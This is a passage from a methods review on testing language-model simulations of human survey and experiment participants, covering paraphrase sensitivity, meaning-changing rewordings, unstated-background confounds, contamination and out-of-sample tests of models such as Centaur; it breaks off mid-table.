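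For comparison, they also varied how much the prompt said about the participant, from nothing to a full life story. The table shows the gap between the best and worst scores in percentage points. The anchoring experiment tests whether an arbitrary number influences people's estimates, and the drinking-norms experiment tests whether students think their peers are more comfortable with campus drinking than they are themselves.

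| Model and experiment | Three wordings | Four amounts of description |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, anchoring | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Nemo, drinking norms | 6.0 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, anchoring | 1.3 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, drinking norms | 13.3 | 24.4 |

Wording mattered less than the amount of description in all four rows. The comparison slightly favours that result because it uses four scores for the amount of description and only three for wording. Even when all the differences are random, the gap between the best and worst of four scores tends to be about a fifth larger than the gap among three. This effect is nearly enough to explain the difference in the first row.

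Noise is a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues' error margins for these models' overall scores imply an uncertainty of four or five points in a typical single experiment. Three runs of an unchanged prompt would therefore often differ by seven or eight points, which is larger than three of the four gaps produced by rewording. The test suggests that rewording does limited damage to conclusions of this kind, but two models and two experiments are too few to support much more than that. A 13-point gap would also matter when comparing models, because the best and worst overall scores in the benchmark were only 23 points apart.

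Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, studied how researchers tell a model whom to imitate. They identified three ways to assign a role in 47 earlier papers: "You are a Hispanic woman", "Think of a Hispanic woman", and a short interview in which the person states her gender and ethnicity. They combined these with three ways to convey identity, one of which was just a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia". They used two phrasings of each of the nine resulting prompt types and had five open models answer 100 opinion questions from Pew surveys.

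Prompt type made only a modest difference for OLMo-2-7B, the model that came closest to real opinions. Its average distance from the human answers was 0.12 with the best prompt types and 0.14 with the worst, compared with 0.25 for random answers. The choice of model mattered more, since two of the five models did worse than random answers. One of these, Llama-3.3-70B, usually identified the majority opinion but put over 99.9% of its probability on a single option in 88% of cases.

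The differences were far larger when the models described themselves in their own words. OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English when prompted with "Think of a Hispanic woman" or the equivalent for other Hispanic people, although the prompts were entirely in English. It wrote all of them in English when prompted in the interview format, a difference that multiple-choice questions alone would not have shown.

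Restructuring clauses seems riskier than swapping synonyms. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model labelled texts instead of playing a person. Replacing words with synonyms moved the labels by about three percentage points, which was within the noise. Restructuring the clauses produced differences of 8 to 28 points from the other phrasings. If simulated people react the same way, a researcher who tests only synonyms will overestimate how robust her simulation is.

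### How to run a paraphrase test

These experiments first require versions that mean the same thing. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) had simulated shoppers react to 50 versions of the sentence "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers." A language model wrote the versions and checked that they were equivalent. They included "I'm interested in buying a pair of running shoes" and "I'd like to shop for some stylish sneakers." A real shopper might well want stylish sneakers but not running shoes, so some of the apparent sensitivity to wording could be a sensible response to a different product.

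Human raters would probably have caught this. A researcher can show them both versions, without saying what she expects, and ask whether anyone could reasonably answer the two differently. Giving each version to a random half of a human sample provides stronger evidence, but if about 75% of respondents say yes, estimating the difference between two wordings to within three percentage points requires roughly 1,600 people per wording. Most researchers will have to rely on raters for the full set and test only a few wordings on respondents.

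Each wording also needs a separate call to the model that includes nothing from the other version. *Simulating Lay Health-Seeking Behavior with LLM Personas and Illness Vignettes* (Harada, 2026), a small preprint, had Gemini 2.5 Flash play people with symptoms who choose one of ten actions, from waiting to calling an ambulance. One prompt described the person in a paragraph and the other in a list of attributes. When both versions ran in the same batch, the chosen actions were identical in all 40 cases. When they ran separately on 24 cases, the actions differed in 0%, 8% and 46% of cases over three rounds. In the batch, the earlier answers were in the model's context when it produced the later ones, so it may have repeated them.

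Research software can cause the same problem without the researcher noticing. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* describes a tool in which an agent's memory is on by default, so each question and answer becomes part of the context for the next question. That suits an experiment with several rounds, but in a paraphrase test the agent's answer to the first wording would be in its context when it answers the second. The researcher should therefore use a fresh agent for each wording.

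Repeating the unchanged prompt shows how much of a difference is run-to-run noise. In Harada's three separate rounds, answers to the paragraph version matched the most common answer for the same case only 62.5% of the time, which implies that two runs of that unchanged prompt disagreed, on average, in at least 56% of cases. The two different prompts disagreed less often than that even in the worst round, at 46%, so that figure is not good evidence that the wording mattered. The 0% is also suspicious, because two independent runs of such an erratic simulation would be very unlikely to agree in all 24 cases. This suggests that something still linked the supposedly separate runs.

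Finally, a test needs several wordings, and more simulated people are no substitute for them. Suppose a phrase such as "in the market for" makes nearly every simulated shopper a little keener to buy. Asking 1,000 shoppers instead of 100 will measure that push more precisely but will not average it out. Helm and Priebe describe the chance $p_{ij}$ that shopper *i* says yes to wording *j* with the model

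$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $p_i$ is shopper *i*'s underlying chance of saying yes, $u_j$ is the effect of wording *j* shared by all shoppers, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the additional effect of wording *j* on shopper *i*. Ordinary statistical tests treat the shoppers as independent, which is wrong whenever $u_j$ varies between wordings.

To see how much harm this does, they split the sneaker sentences into two groups and tested for a difference between them. A sound test should give a false alarm about 5% of the time. With 50 shoppers, five wordings per group and five repeats, a standard sign test gave one 35–71% of the time in nine of the ten models. The tenth model answered yes every time. The false alarm rate rose with the number of shoppers, and was at most 32% with ten.

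Their solution treats the wording as the unit of analysis. The researcher pairs each sneaker sentence with one about boots and averages the difference over all shoppers, which gives one number per pair. She then flips the signs of these numbers at random many times and checks how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the real one. This reduced false alarms to 7% or less in the same set-up.

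It also makes new wordings a better use of queries than repeats. With 20 wordings and five repeats, the test detected a difference between sneakers and boots every time for a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model. With five wordings and 20 repeats, it did so 49% of the time, for the same number of queries. Part of the gain arises because five wordings allow only 32 possible patterns of signs, so the smallest exact p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Researchers therefore need at least six wordings to use this test.

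Results also depend on the choice of model, however many wordings are tested. Helm and Priebe tested models from the Mistral-3 and Qwen-3 families. Of two models with about eight billion parameters each, the Mistral model preferred sneakers and the Qwen model preferred boots. None of the experiments in this section covers the strongest models now available, whose answers may be steadier.

### People react to wording too

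An obvious objection is that survey researchers have struggled with wording effects for decades. People are less willing to "forbid" something than to "not allow" it, and in written surveys they favour options near the top of a list. A simulation that reproduced these habits would be more accurate than one that ignored them, so the fair standard is how much people change. If *h* and *h′* are the human results under the two wordings and *s* and *s′* the simulated ones, the error to report is

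$$E = (s' - s) - (h' - h).$$

In the rent-cap example, the error is 15 points if the agents stay at 75% while real tenants drop to 60%, and −15 points if the tenants stay at 75% while the agents drop to 60%.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models, including several versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, on Pew survey questions. They changed the questions in five ways known to shift people's answers, such as reversing the order of the options or adding "don't know". They also introduced typing errors and scrambled letters, which earlier research had found do not affect people's answers. A human-like model's answers should shift with the first kind of change but not with the second.

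No model matched the human pattern on all five biases, and every model reacted to at least some of the typing errors. Further training on human feedback, which turns a raw language model into a chat assistant, seemed to make the match worse. Chat versions of Llama 2 reacted less than the raw versions to the changes that sway people, and usually more to the typing errors. How well a model matched the overall distribution of human opinions was also a poor guide to whether it would match these wording effects.

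Tjuatja and colleagues took their human results from earlier studies, mostly on other questions, and compared only the direction of each effect. They could therefore show that a model's answers shifted in the wrong direction, but not that they shifted, say, 10 points too far. Calculating *E* requires asking people and models the same pairs of questions.

Some sensitivity to wording may reflect real ambiguity. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that when models label texts, the labels generally vary more across prompts for texts that human coders disagree about, though the pattern varies between models. Small changes of wording may likewise change a simulated respondent's answer when the question is one people find hard to decide.

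Agents can also change their answers less than people do. One experiment that Liu and colleagues rebuilt uses a famous problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. Most people prefer a certain outcome to a gamble when the options are described by how many will be saved, but prefer the gamble when the same options are described by how many will die. Later studies have confirmed this effect in people. Most of the simulated participants favoured the certain option under both wordings.

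## Experiments that change the meaning or the social context

Tests that change the meaning can catch an agent that never changes its answers, which paraphrase tests cannot. Each change needs new human data, so these tests cost more, and there are fewer of them.

### Thirty moral scenarios

In 2023 Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. Schröder and colleagues suspected that the scenarios were too close to the model's training data. They reworded 30 of the scenarios slightly to change their meaning, sometimes by changing a single letter. In one scenario, Person X cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which they changed to "to shave him".

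Schröder's team recruited 400 Americans online and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original scenarios or the reworded ones, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur (the version of Llama fine-tuned on psychology experiments) each rated both sets ten times. The table gives average ratings for four of the scenarios.

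| Original → rewording | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Taking a shortcut on → running on a marathon course in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |

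The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but only at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. The rewording moved people's average rating by 2.20 points per scenario, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur. It pushed people's average across the neutral point in eight of the 30 scenarios, but never did so for GPT-4o-mini.

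The published averages also show that a correlation of 0.99 was easy to reach on the original scenarios. People's ratings of these form two tight clusters, one near +3 and the other near −2.7, so a rule that gave +4 to every scenario people approved of and −4 to the rest would have a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings. If the rule gave each rewording the same score as its original, its correlation with people's ratings of the rewordings would be 0.52. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.53, hardly better than this rule, which ignores every edit. Llama (0.64) and Centaur (0.61) did somewhat better.

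People disagreed with one another more about the rewordings, but this explains little of the drop. With nearly 190 people per version, the human averages are accurate to about 0.3 points.

### Objections to the experiment

Some of the rewordings are very odd. In one, a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, someone offers to help a neighbour paint his dog. A model might reasonably treat such sentences as typing errors and rate what the writer probably meant, although the instructions warned both people and models that strange wording was not a mistake. Oddness cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini also failed on ordinary sentences, such as the one about running on a marathon course.

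Unlike the people, the models also saw some example scenarios with ratings before they gave their own. Schröder's team did this to follow Dillion's procedure. The examples may have encouraged the models to rate a new scenario like the example it most resembled. Running the test without examples would show whether they did.

Schröder and colleagues correlated each group's ratings of the original scenarios with its ratings of the rewordings. The correlation was 0.54 for people, 0.80 for Llama and 0.83 for Centaur, and neither model differed significantly from people on this measure. This is weak evidence that the two models behave like people, because with only 30 scenarios and a correction for eight tests, a model would have needed a correlation of about 0.86 to count as different. The models' ratings also moved little more than half as far as people's did, and separate regression lines for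 people and model fitted the data significantly better than a shared line.

The age of the models is a more serious problem. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even when OpenAI released it in 2024, and the size of the shift varied threefold among the four models, so the failure depends on the model. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with models from 2026. The experiment shows that a model can match people almost perfectly on familiar scenarios and still miss small edits almost completely, but it provides little evidence of how common this is today.

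More recent work suggests that models' moral judgments are still unstable. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), four models judged whether people who described a personal conflict were in the wrong. Adding a trivial detail, such as that a conversation took place over breakfast, reversed 6.9% of verdicts. Adding that most people thought the narrator had overreacted reversed 11.6%. Replacing the usual question "AITA" (short for "Am I the asshole?") with "Am I at fault" reversed 21.3%. The models gave their own verdicts and were not simulating anyone, but a simulated agent that responded the same way would react more to the phrasing of the question than to being told what other people think.

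### A 2026 model that reacts too little

In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) compared a recent model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, with people who had received new information. They rebuilt two published experiments on climate opinion. In one, with 4,003 American participants, the treatment group learned that 79% of Americans think people in the country should try to fight global warming. The researchers gave Sonnet each respondent's earlier answers and had it respond with and without the new information, in separate sessions.

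The information shifted people's scores on a six-question index of beliefs about others' views by 0.351 standard deviations. It shifted the simulated respondents' scores by 0.065, less than a fifth as much. Shao and colleagues chose to emphasise this index after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than a planned test. The result still shows that underreaction is not limited to 2024 models.

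The results of the planned tests were better, with Sonnet passing three of the four. Each test passed if the simulated effect on people's intentions, for example to discuss climate change, was within 0.10 standard deviations of the human effect. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the information had changed people's intentions so little that a simulation in which nobody reacted would have passed all four.

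A researcher can find this out before running any simulation. If *b* is the human effect, *SE* its standard error and δ the largest error she will accept, a simulation that always predicts zero passes whenever

$$|b| + 1.645\,SE < \delta.$$

With a human effect of 0.04, a standard error of 0.03 and a margin of 0.10, the left side is 0.089, which is below the margin, so a prediction of no effect counts as a match. Shao and colleagues applied this check to GPT-4's predictions for 70 American survey experiments and found that predicting zero would also have passed in 42 of GPT-4's 58 matches. The other 16 are better evidence, because a model with the same noise but no real reaction would have produced only one or two such matches. A test that changes the meaning is therefore informative only if the change shifts people's responses by clearly more than the margin, as Schröder's rewordings did.

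### The hospital game

Greiche and colleagues tried to measure selective robustness in a pilot study. The model plays the manager of emergency supplies at Hospital A, who must send a batch to Hospital B or keep it, while the manager of Hospital B faces the same choice. If both send, each hospital gets 3 points, and if both keep, each gets 1. If only one sends, that hospital gets 0 and the other gets 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because keeping earns a hospital more whatever the other does, yet both do better if both send than if both keep.

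The game is set in one of two social worlds. In the regional world, a shared arrangement covers both hospitals' supply needs, while in the local world each hospital has its own arrangement. The points are the same in both worlds, but Greiche's team predicted in advance that agents would send supplies more often in the regional world.

They also varied the background information in the prompt. The basic version added none, and the other four added irrelevant detail about stock records, general facts about the manager's job, an explanation of how the shortage procedure applies to this decision, or the same explanation with a statement that the manager's role requires following the procedure. They wrote every version in four forms meant to be equivalent: standard prose, bullet points, a table and a second prose version. This gave 2 × 5 × 4 = 40 cells for each of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol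 and GPT-5.6 Terra, with ten calls per cell.

Let $p_{w,f}$ be the probability that the agent sends the batch in world *w* when the prompt has form *f*, with *f* = 0 for standard prose. *Surface sensitivity* is the average distance between standard prose and the other three forms:

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{w}\frac{1}{3}\sum_{f=1}^{3}\left|p_{w,f}-p_{w,0}\right|.$$

*World responsiveness* is the difference between the two worlds, averaged over all four forms:

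$$R = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{f=0}^{3}\left(p_{\text{regional},f}-p_{\text{local},f}\right).$$

A good agent has a low *S* and a positive *R*. The table gives both in percentage points.

| Added context | Sol, *S* | Sol, *R* | Terra, *S* | Terra, *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 33.9 | 19.8 | 38.6 |
| Irrelevant detail | 14.2 | 6.7 | 15.4 | 23.7 |
| General facts about the job | 27.9 | 51.1 | 30.6 | −2.1 |
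| How the procedure applies | 3.7 | 85.9 | 13.2 | 57.2 |
| Duty to follow the procedure | 3.9 | 92.0 | 15.0 | 77.1 |

Irrelevant facts about stock records made Sol's answers much steadier across the four forms of the prompt, but also nearly removed the difference between its answers in the two worlds. A researcher who measured only surface sensitivity would have concluded that these facts improve the simulation. Explaining how the procedure applies made Sol steadier and more responsive. Terra also became more responsive, but its answers still depended on the form of the prompt.

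Terra's worst case occurred in the local world, when the prompt stated the manager's duty. Terra sent the batch with a probability of 89.9% under the second prose version and at most 0.9% under the other three forms. The second version states the same facts, mostly with the clauses in a different order. The averages in the table hide this failure. Nearly all of Terra's surface sensitivity of 15.0 comes from this case. Its responsiveness of 77.1 is an average over three forms where the worlds differ by more than 99 points and one where they differ by 10.

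Greiche and colleagues point out several limitations. The prompts that explain the procedure also say more about the difference between regional and local arrangements, so the models may have reacted because that difference was more noticeable. No independent raters checked that the four forms have the same meaning, or that the purely descriptive prompts don't hint at an obligation. The study covers one decision and two models from the same family. No people played the game, so it is unknown whether a response of 92 points is realistic or greatly exaggerated. Both models ran with reasoning turned off, and agents that reason before answering may behave differently.

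### Audits of simulated opinions

In simulations of online debate, the changed context is usually another person's latest message. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, studied how much a single message changes a simulated user's stance. They collected 1,821 Reddit conversations about the language models DeepSeek, Claude and Llama. In each, they hid a user's final message and had GPT-5.2 predict whether that user would end up negative, neutral or positive about the model under discussion.

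Another model then revised the last message the user had received. It paraphrased the message, rewrote it to explain and address the user's concerns, added new arguments in favour of the model under discussion, or replaced it with a meme. GPT-5.2 then predicted the user's stance again.

The average prediction before any revision was 0.179, on a scale where negative is −1, neutral is 0 and positive is 1. Paraphrasing lowered it by 0.007, while explaining raised it by 0.031, adding arguments by 0.080 and the meme by 0.088. Zhang and colleagues report the last two as increases of 44.8% and 49.3%, which are large because the starting value is low. A shift of 0.080 is equivalent to eight users in 100 moving up one step. Added arguments moved the predictions of Qwen3.5-Plus by about 0.20, more than twice as far as those of GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. A repeat with 1,200 conversations on four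 other topics, including nuclear energy and the keto diet, gave similar results for GPT-5.2.

This resembles selective robustness, since new arguments moved the average and paraphrases did not. Individual predictions were less steady, and the predicted stance changed in about 7–8% of conversations when the team regenerated the paraphrases with a different prompt or temperature. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average, but they matter when simulating particular users.

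The audit cannot show whether the simulated users were too easily swayed. Zhang and colleagues describe all the revisions as meaning-preserving because three human annotators checked that they stayed on topic and kept the core argument. But the instruction for added arguments was to include new points designed to persuade the user, which would change some real people's minds too. The model was also prompted to consider how arguments and tone might influence the user, which encourages it to predict a shift.

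The accuracy check is also weaker than it looks, because the answers counted as correct came from a language model that had read the hidden message, not from the users or human coders. GPT-5.2's predictions matched those answers 78% of the time. The paper states that it did not compare the shifts with real changes of opinion, which would require showing real users either the original or the revised message.

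### Unstated background as a confound

An agent may react in the right direction for the wrong reason. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, identify a cause unrelated to the model's capability. When a researcher changes one fact in a prompt, the model's assumptions about everything the prompt leaves out may also change.

Suppose a shop normally sells a 12-pack of Coca-Cola for $8.26, and a researcher wants to know how many customers would still buy it at $16.52. In an experiment with people, she shows each participant one price at random. The price shown does not affect what they paid last time or what they think other brands cost. For a simulated customer, the model has to fill in these details, and it may treat $16.52 as a sign of an expensive shop or a period of inflation, where other brands cost more too. The simulated customer then has less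 reason to switch brands, so the simulation underestimates the effect of the price.

Gui and Toubia tested this with GPT-4o-mini on 40 groceries, each at 11 prices from zero to twice the normal price. They first asked the model to fill in details missing from the prompt. When the stated price was higher, the model also gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product and a later expiry date. They then asked whether the customer would buy. Among nearly 1,000 Americans who answered the same question, purchases fell steadily as the price rose. The simulated purchases rose at first and then fell, even with the zero prices excluded.

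The distinction is a standard one in the study of causes. The researcher wants

$$P(\text{buy} \mid do(\text{price}=16.52)),$$

the probability of a purchase when someone sets the price and leaves everything else alone. The prompt can equally be read as asking for

$$P(\text{buy} \mid \text{price}=16.52),$$

the probability of a purchase in the kinds of situation where that price occurs. These have different answers, and a prompt that does not distinguish them cannot get both right, however good the model is.

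Whether a simulated person's other traits should change along with the one a researcher edits depends on the human benchmark. If she turns a simulated nurse from Ohio from a tenant into a landlord, the model may also assume that the nurse is older and richer. That assumption is useful if the benchmark compares real landlords with real tenants, because the two groups differ in those ways, but it is an error if the benchmark comes from an experiment that asked a random half of participants to imagine owning three flats.

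Gui and Toubia tried to solve this by stating more of the background. They created 500 simulated customers per product, with fixed ages, incomes and other traits, and showed each one every price. This improved the results but did not fully correct them. When they also fixed the price of a competing cola at $8.26, the agents always bought Coca-Cola at or below that price and never above it. Real shoppers often do not know what the other brand costs, but every agent saw its price in the prompt.

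Adding more detail about the person can also make the simulation less accurate. In a version based on real survey participants, the average error in the predicted probability of buying was 0.225 with 14 demographic traits. Adding a score for how freely each person spends money reduced the error to 0.097, but with 30 traits in the prompt it rose again to 0.193. Gui and Toubia suggest that agents give too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. But they added the traits in a single fixed order, so a few unhelpful ones, such as the score for risk aversion, may have caused most of the increase.

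### Describing the experiment to the agent

Gui and Toubia's solution is to tell the model about the experiment. Their revised prompt states that the price is drawn at random from a given range and that the customer sees only one price and does not know about the draw. This reduced the error in every GPT model they tested, by 1% to over 60%. GPT-4o-mini's error fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still very large for a probability. Fine-tuning on human answers about other kinds of product reduced it to 0.134, or to 0.113 when the experiment was also described.

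The revised prompt also changes the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers, so some of the gain may come from the new role. A model in that role is no longer a simulated agent in the usual sense, because it forecasts what someone else will do.

*Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* tests the remedy without this change of role, by adding a description of the conditions to each agent's instructions. In the grocery task, this was enough to make purchases fall as the price rose in all five models tested, none of which showed this pattern without it. GPT-4o's written reasoning suggested another cause of the original failure. The model had treated a price of zero as a mistake or a trick and did not buy.

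Describing the conditions was not always enough to reproduce human behaviour in games where players must draw conclusions from what others do. In one game, a product is equally likely to be worth $3.50 or nothing, and each period of waiting costs the buyer $1. No buyer knows the product's value in one condition, while about half do in the other, which makes an empty queue a bad sign and a long one a good sign. When some buyers know the value, people are less willing to buy at an empty queue and less put off by a longer wait.

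With the standard instructions, GPT-4o reproduced neither effect. When the instructions described the conditions, it bought less often at an empty queue but never bought when there was a queue. It reproduced both effects only when it was also told to consider what the visible cue suggests and update its beliefs. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 needed only the description, while Claude 4.0 Sonnet needed the further instruction too. In a crowdfunding game, the description was enough for every model except GPT-4o, and Claude succeeded even without it.

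The further instruction weakens the result because it tells the agent the mechanism that the original experiment was designed to detect. A researcher studying a new question would not know which mechanism to describe. A simulation also counted as successful if it produced a significant effect in the right direction, regardless of its size. In the successful GPT-4o simulation, the first effect was at most half as large as in three human samples, and the second was nearly twice the largest human estimate.

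Describing the experimental design to the agent makes the simulation less realistic. Experimenters usually hide the design from participants because people who know what a study compares may guess the hypothesis and act accordingly, and because real shoppers see one price, not a list of possible ones. An agent told that the price varies may give it more weight than a shopper would, or reproduce the textbook falling demand curve. To measure the description's effect, a researcher can run the simulation with and without it and compare both versions with the human benchmark. If the effect under study appears only when the agent is told what the experiment compares, the model may be reproducing what it has learned about the usual results of such experiments.

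## Tests against human experiments the model has not seen

A model that has learned how experiments usually turn out can score well on published studies and still fail on a new one. Researchers call it *contamination* when a model's training data include material from the test. The data may contain the results, perhaps in a paper's abstract, or only the questionnaire or the rules of the game. Contamination inflates a simulation's score on questions that people have already answered without improving its predictions for new questions.

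The best protection is to test on results that were unpublished when the model's training data ended. The model may still have learned from similar studies, but so have human experts who predict new results.

Many experiments that researchers call unseen fall short of this, because the researchers have only kept them out of their own fine-tuning data.

### Centaur's three tests

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on three human experiments it had not seen. Each was meant to differ more from its fine-tuning data, Psych-101, than the one before.

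The mildest change was a new cover story for a well-known learning task. In the Psych-101 version, players choose one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then choose where on the planet to look for treasure. The test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. The next test, Maggie's farm, added a third option to a task in which people choose repeatedly between two options and learn from the payoffs. The last test used a new domain, logical reasoning, with questions based on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT).

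The table gives the negative log-likelihood in each test, where lower is better. The last column shows what blind guessing would score.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Cognitive model | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available | 1.61 with five options |

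This was an early stress grid with human data for every test. It was incomplete because each test changed one thing at a time, so it doesn't show how Centaur would do with magic carpets and a third option together.

Centaur passed the carpet-story test, which is best seen as a test of invariance. The story leaves the structure of the task unchanged, so a model could pass by ignoring the story and applying what it had learned from the spaceship version. Centaur also receives each person's earlier choices before it predicts the next one, and researchers dispute how much its accuracy depends on shortcuts in that history.

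Maggie's farm is closer to Centaur's training data than it first appears. Psych-101 contains no task of this type with exactly three options, but according to a footnote in the paper it contains some with more than three. Three options therefore lie between cases in Centaur's training data. The cognitive model is a poor comparison because it did little better than guessing, so Llama is a fairer one. Centaur's score of 0.42 corresponds to a typical probability of 66% for the option the person chose, compared with 54% for Llama.

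Logical reasoning is the domain furthest from Psych-101, which includes probabilistic and causal reasoning but no logic problems, and it gave the least convincing result. LSAT questions normally have five options. If the experiment kept that format and the score covers only those answers, random guessing would have scored slightly better than Centaur. Fine-tuning may have helped mainly by making the model less confident, since Llama could score very badly when it gave the correct answer a high probability and people got it wrong. LSAT questions are also widely available online, so the domain was probably not new to Llama.

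Llama's training data may include all three published experiments, but that alone cannot explain Centaur's advantage, because Centaur is a fine-tuned version of Llama and shares its earlier training. Centaur also did well on six further kinds of experiment outside Psych-101, including moral decisions and economic games.

In all of these tests the model predicted a real person's next choice. In a silicon sample there is no real person, so any earlier answers the model builds on are its own. Binz and colleagues did run Centaur this way, and its behaviour resembled people's, but they report this for only three tasks, at least two of which are in Psych-101, its training data.

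### Familiar and new experiments

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned fourteen smaller models on Psych-101. They tested the models on new participants in familiar experiments and on eighteen experiments that are not in Psych-101. Their main analysis covers eight Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with about 70 billion for Centaur.

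| Negative log-likelihood | Familiar experiments | Eighteen new experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight models | 0.509 | 0.788 |
| Worst of the eight models | 0.537 | 1.033 |
| Improvement from a tenfold larger Qwen | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Improvement from a tenfold larger Llama | 0.026 | 0.172 |
| Best model without fine-tuning | 0.647 | 0.869 |

The eight models score almost the same on familiar experiments, with a gap of 0.028 between best and worst, but the gap is 0.244 on new ones. This means the best model typically gives people's actual choices about 3% more probability than the worst on familiar experiments and 28% more on new ones. The gap may be wider partly because the new experiments are harder to predict, which leaves more room for models to differ. But it also grows from about 5% of the average score to about 27%, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

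All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best unmodified model, Qwen3-14B, on familiar experiments, but only three did so on new ones. Fine-tuning did not necessarily harm the other eleven, since most are much smaller than Qwen3-14B, but their good scores on Psych-101 were a poor guide to their performance elsewhere. A researcher who compared the fine-tuned models only on familiar experiments could reasonably choose the smallest, because it costs least to run and scores about the same as the others, and would discover its disadvantage only when she turned to a new experiment.

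Fine-tuning on social science experiments can also improve predictions for new studies. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, by Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, used 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies left out of training entirely, fine-tuning brought the best model's answers 26% or 36% closer to the distribution of human answers, depending on the version of the paper.

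Most researchers use a commercial chat model without fine-tuning it themselves. Its developer has already trained it further to be a helpful assistant, a step called *post-training*. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) examined the effects of this step in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, which contains nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people. This dataset is the successor to Psych-101 and the source of Oh and Gobet's new experiments. They then compared *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, with post-trained versions of the same models.

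The base model predicted people's behaviour better than its further-trained versions in almost every comparison. Training models to follow instructions worsened the fit by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and training them to reason step by step worsened it by 0.14. These effects are small but have grown. For models trained to follow instructions, the fit worsened by 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models improved over the same period.

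The assistant's most probable answer matched people's choices less often than the base model's did. Overconfidence about erratic human behaviour therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the assistant's poorer fit, because overconfidence alone would leave the two models' top answers matching equally often. The gap was largest in language and reasoning tasks, where training that rewards correct answers may remove human errors that the base model had learned.

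Further training can also improve a model's fit to people. On Psych-201 tasks outside its training data, Centaur outperformed its starting model by 0.28 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10. Whether training improves or worsens the fit seems to depend on what it rewards. The comparison covers only open models, because the companies behind GPT and Claude do not release the base versions of their current models. Researchers who use those models therefore cannot check how much post-training has reduced the models' human likeness.

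### Choosing instructions on one game and testing them on others

A researcher who cannot retrain a model can still change its instructions. Manning and Horton warned that an instruction such as "offer between $6 and $9" fits one game but fails in the next. To avoid this, they base candidate instructions on a theory of behaviour, choose among them using data from one game, and test the chosen instructions against human data from different games before using them anywhere new.

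They demonstrated it with a game that the economists Arad and Rubinstein published in 2012. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. Requesting 20 is the safe choice, but someone who expects the other player to do that should request 19, someone who expects 19 should request 18, and so on. The number of steps a player takes is called the level of reasoning. Most of the 108 students in the original experiment requested 17 or 18. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, chose 19 in 87% of runs without further instructions.

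Manning and Horton wrote ten instructions, most of which describe a level of reasoning, such as "You vary between a 1 and 2-level thinker." They then looked for the mixture of agents that came closest to the students. If P is the distribution of human requests, $\hat P_\theta$ the distribution that instruction θ produces and $w_\theta$ the share of agents who receive it, the task is to find

$$\min_{w}\; d\Big(P,\ \sum_\theta w_\theta \hat P_\theta\Big), \qquad w_\theta \ge 0,\quad \sum_\theta w_\theta = 1,$$

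where *d* is a distance between distributions. In the best mixture, 47% of agents varied between levels 1 and 3, and 34% between levels 0 and 5.

They tested the mixture on two variants of the game that Arad and Rubinstein had also run. In one, any request below 20 pays 17 shekels, so undercutting the other player further costs nothing. In the other, a player also wins the bonus by asking for 20 when the other asks for 11. For comparison, they fitted mixtures of instructions with no plausible link to the game, such as to act as a historical figure or always pick a certain number. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human answers, where 0 is a perfect match.

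| Instructions | Original game | Costless undercutting | Extra bonus for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
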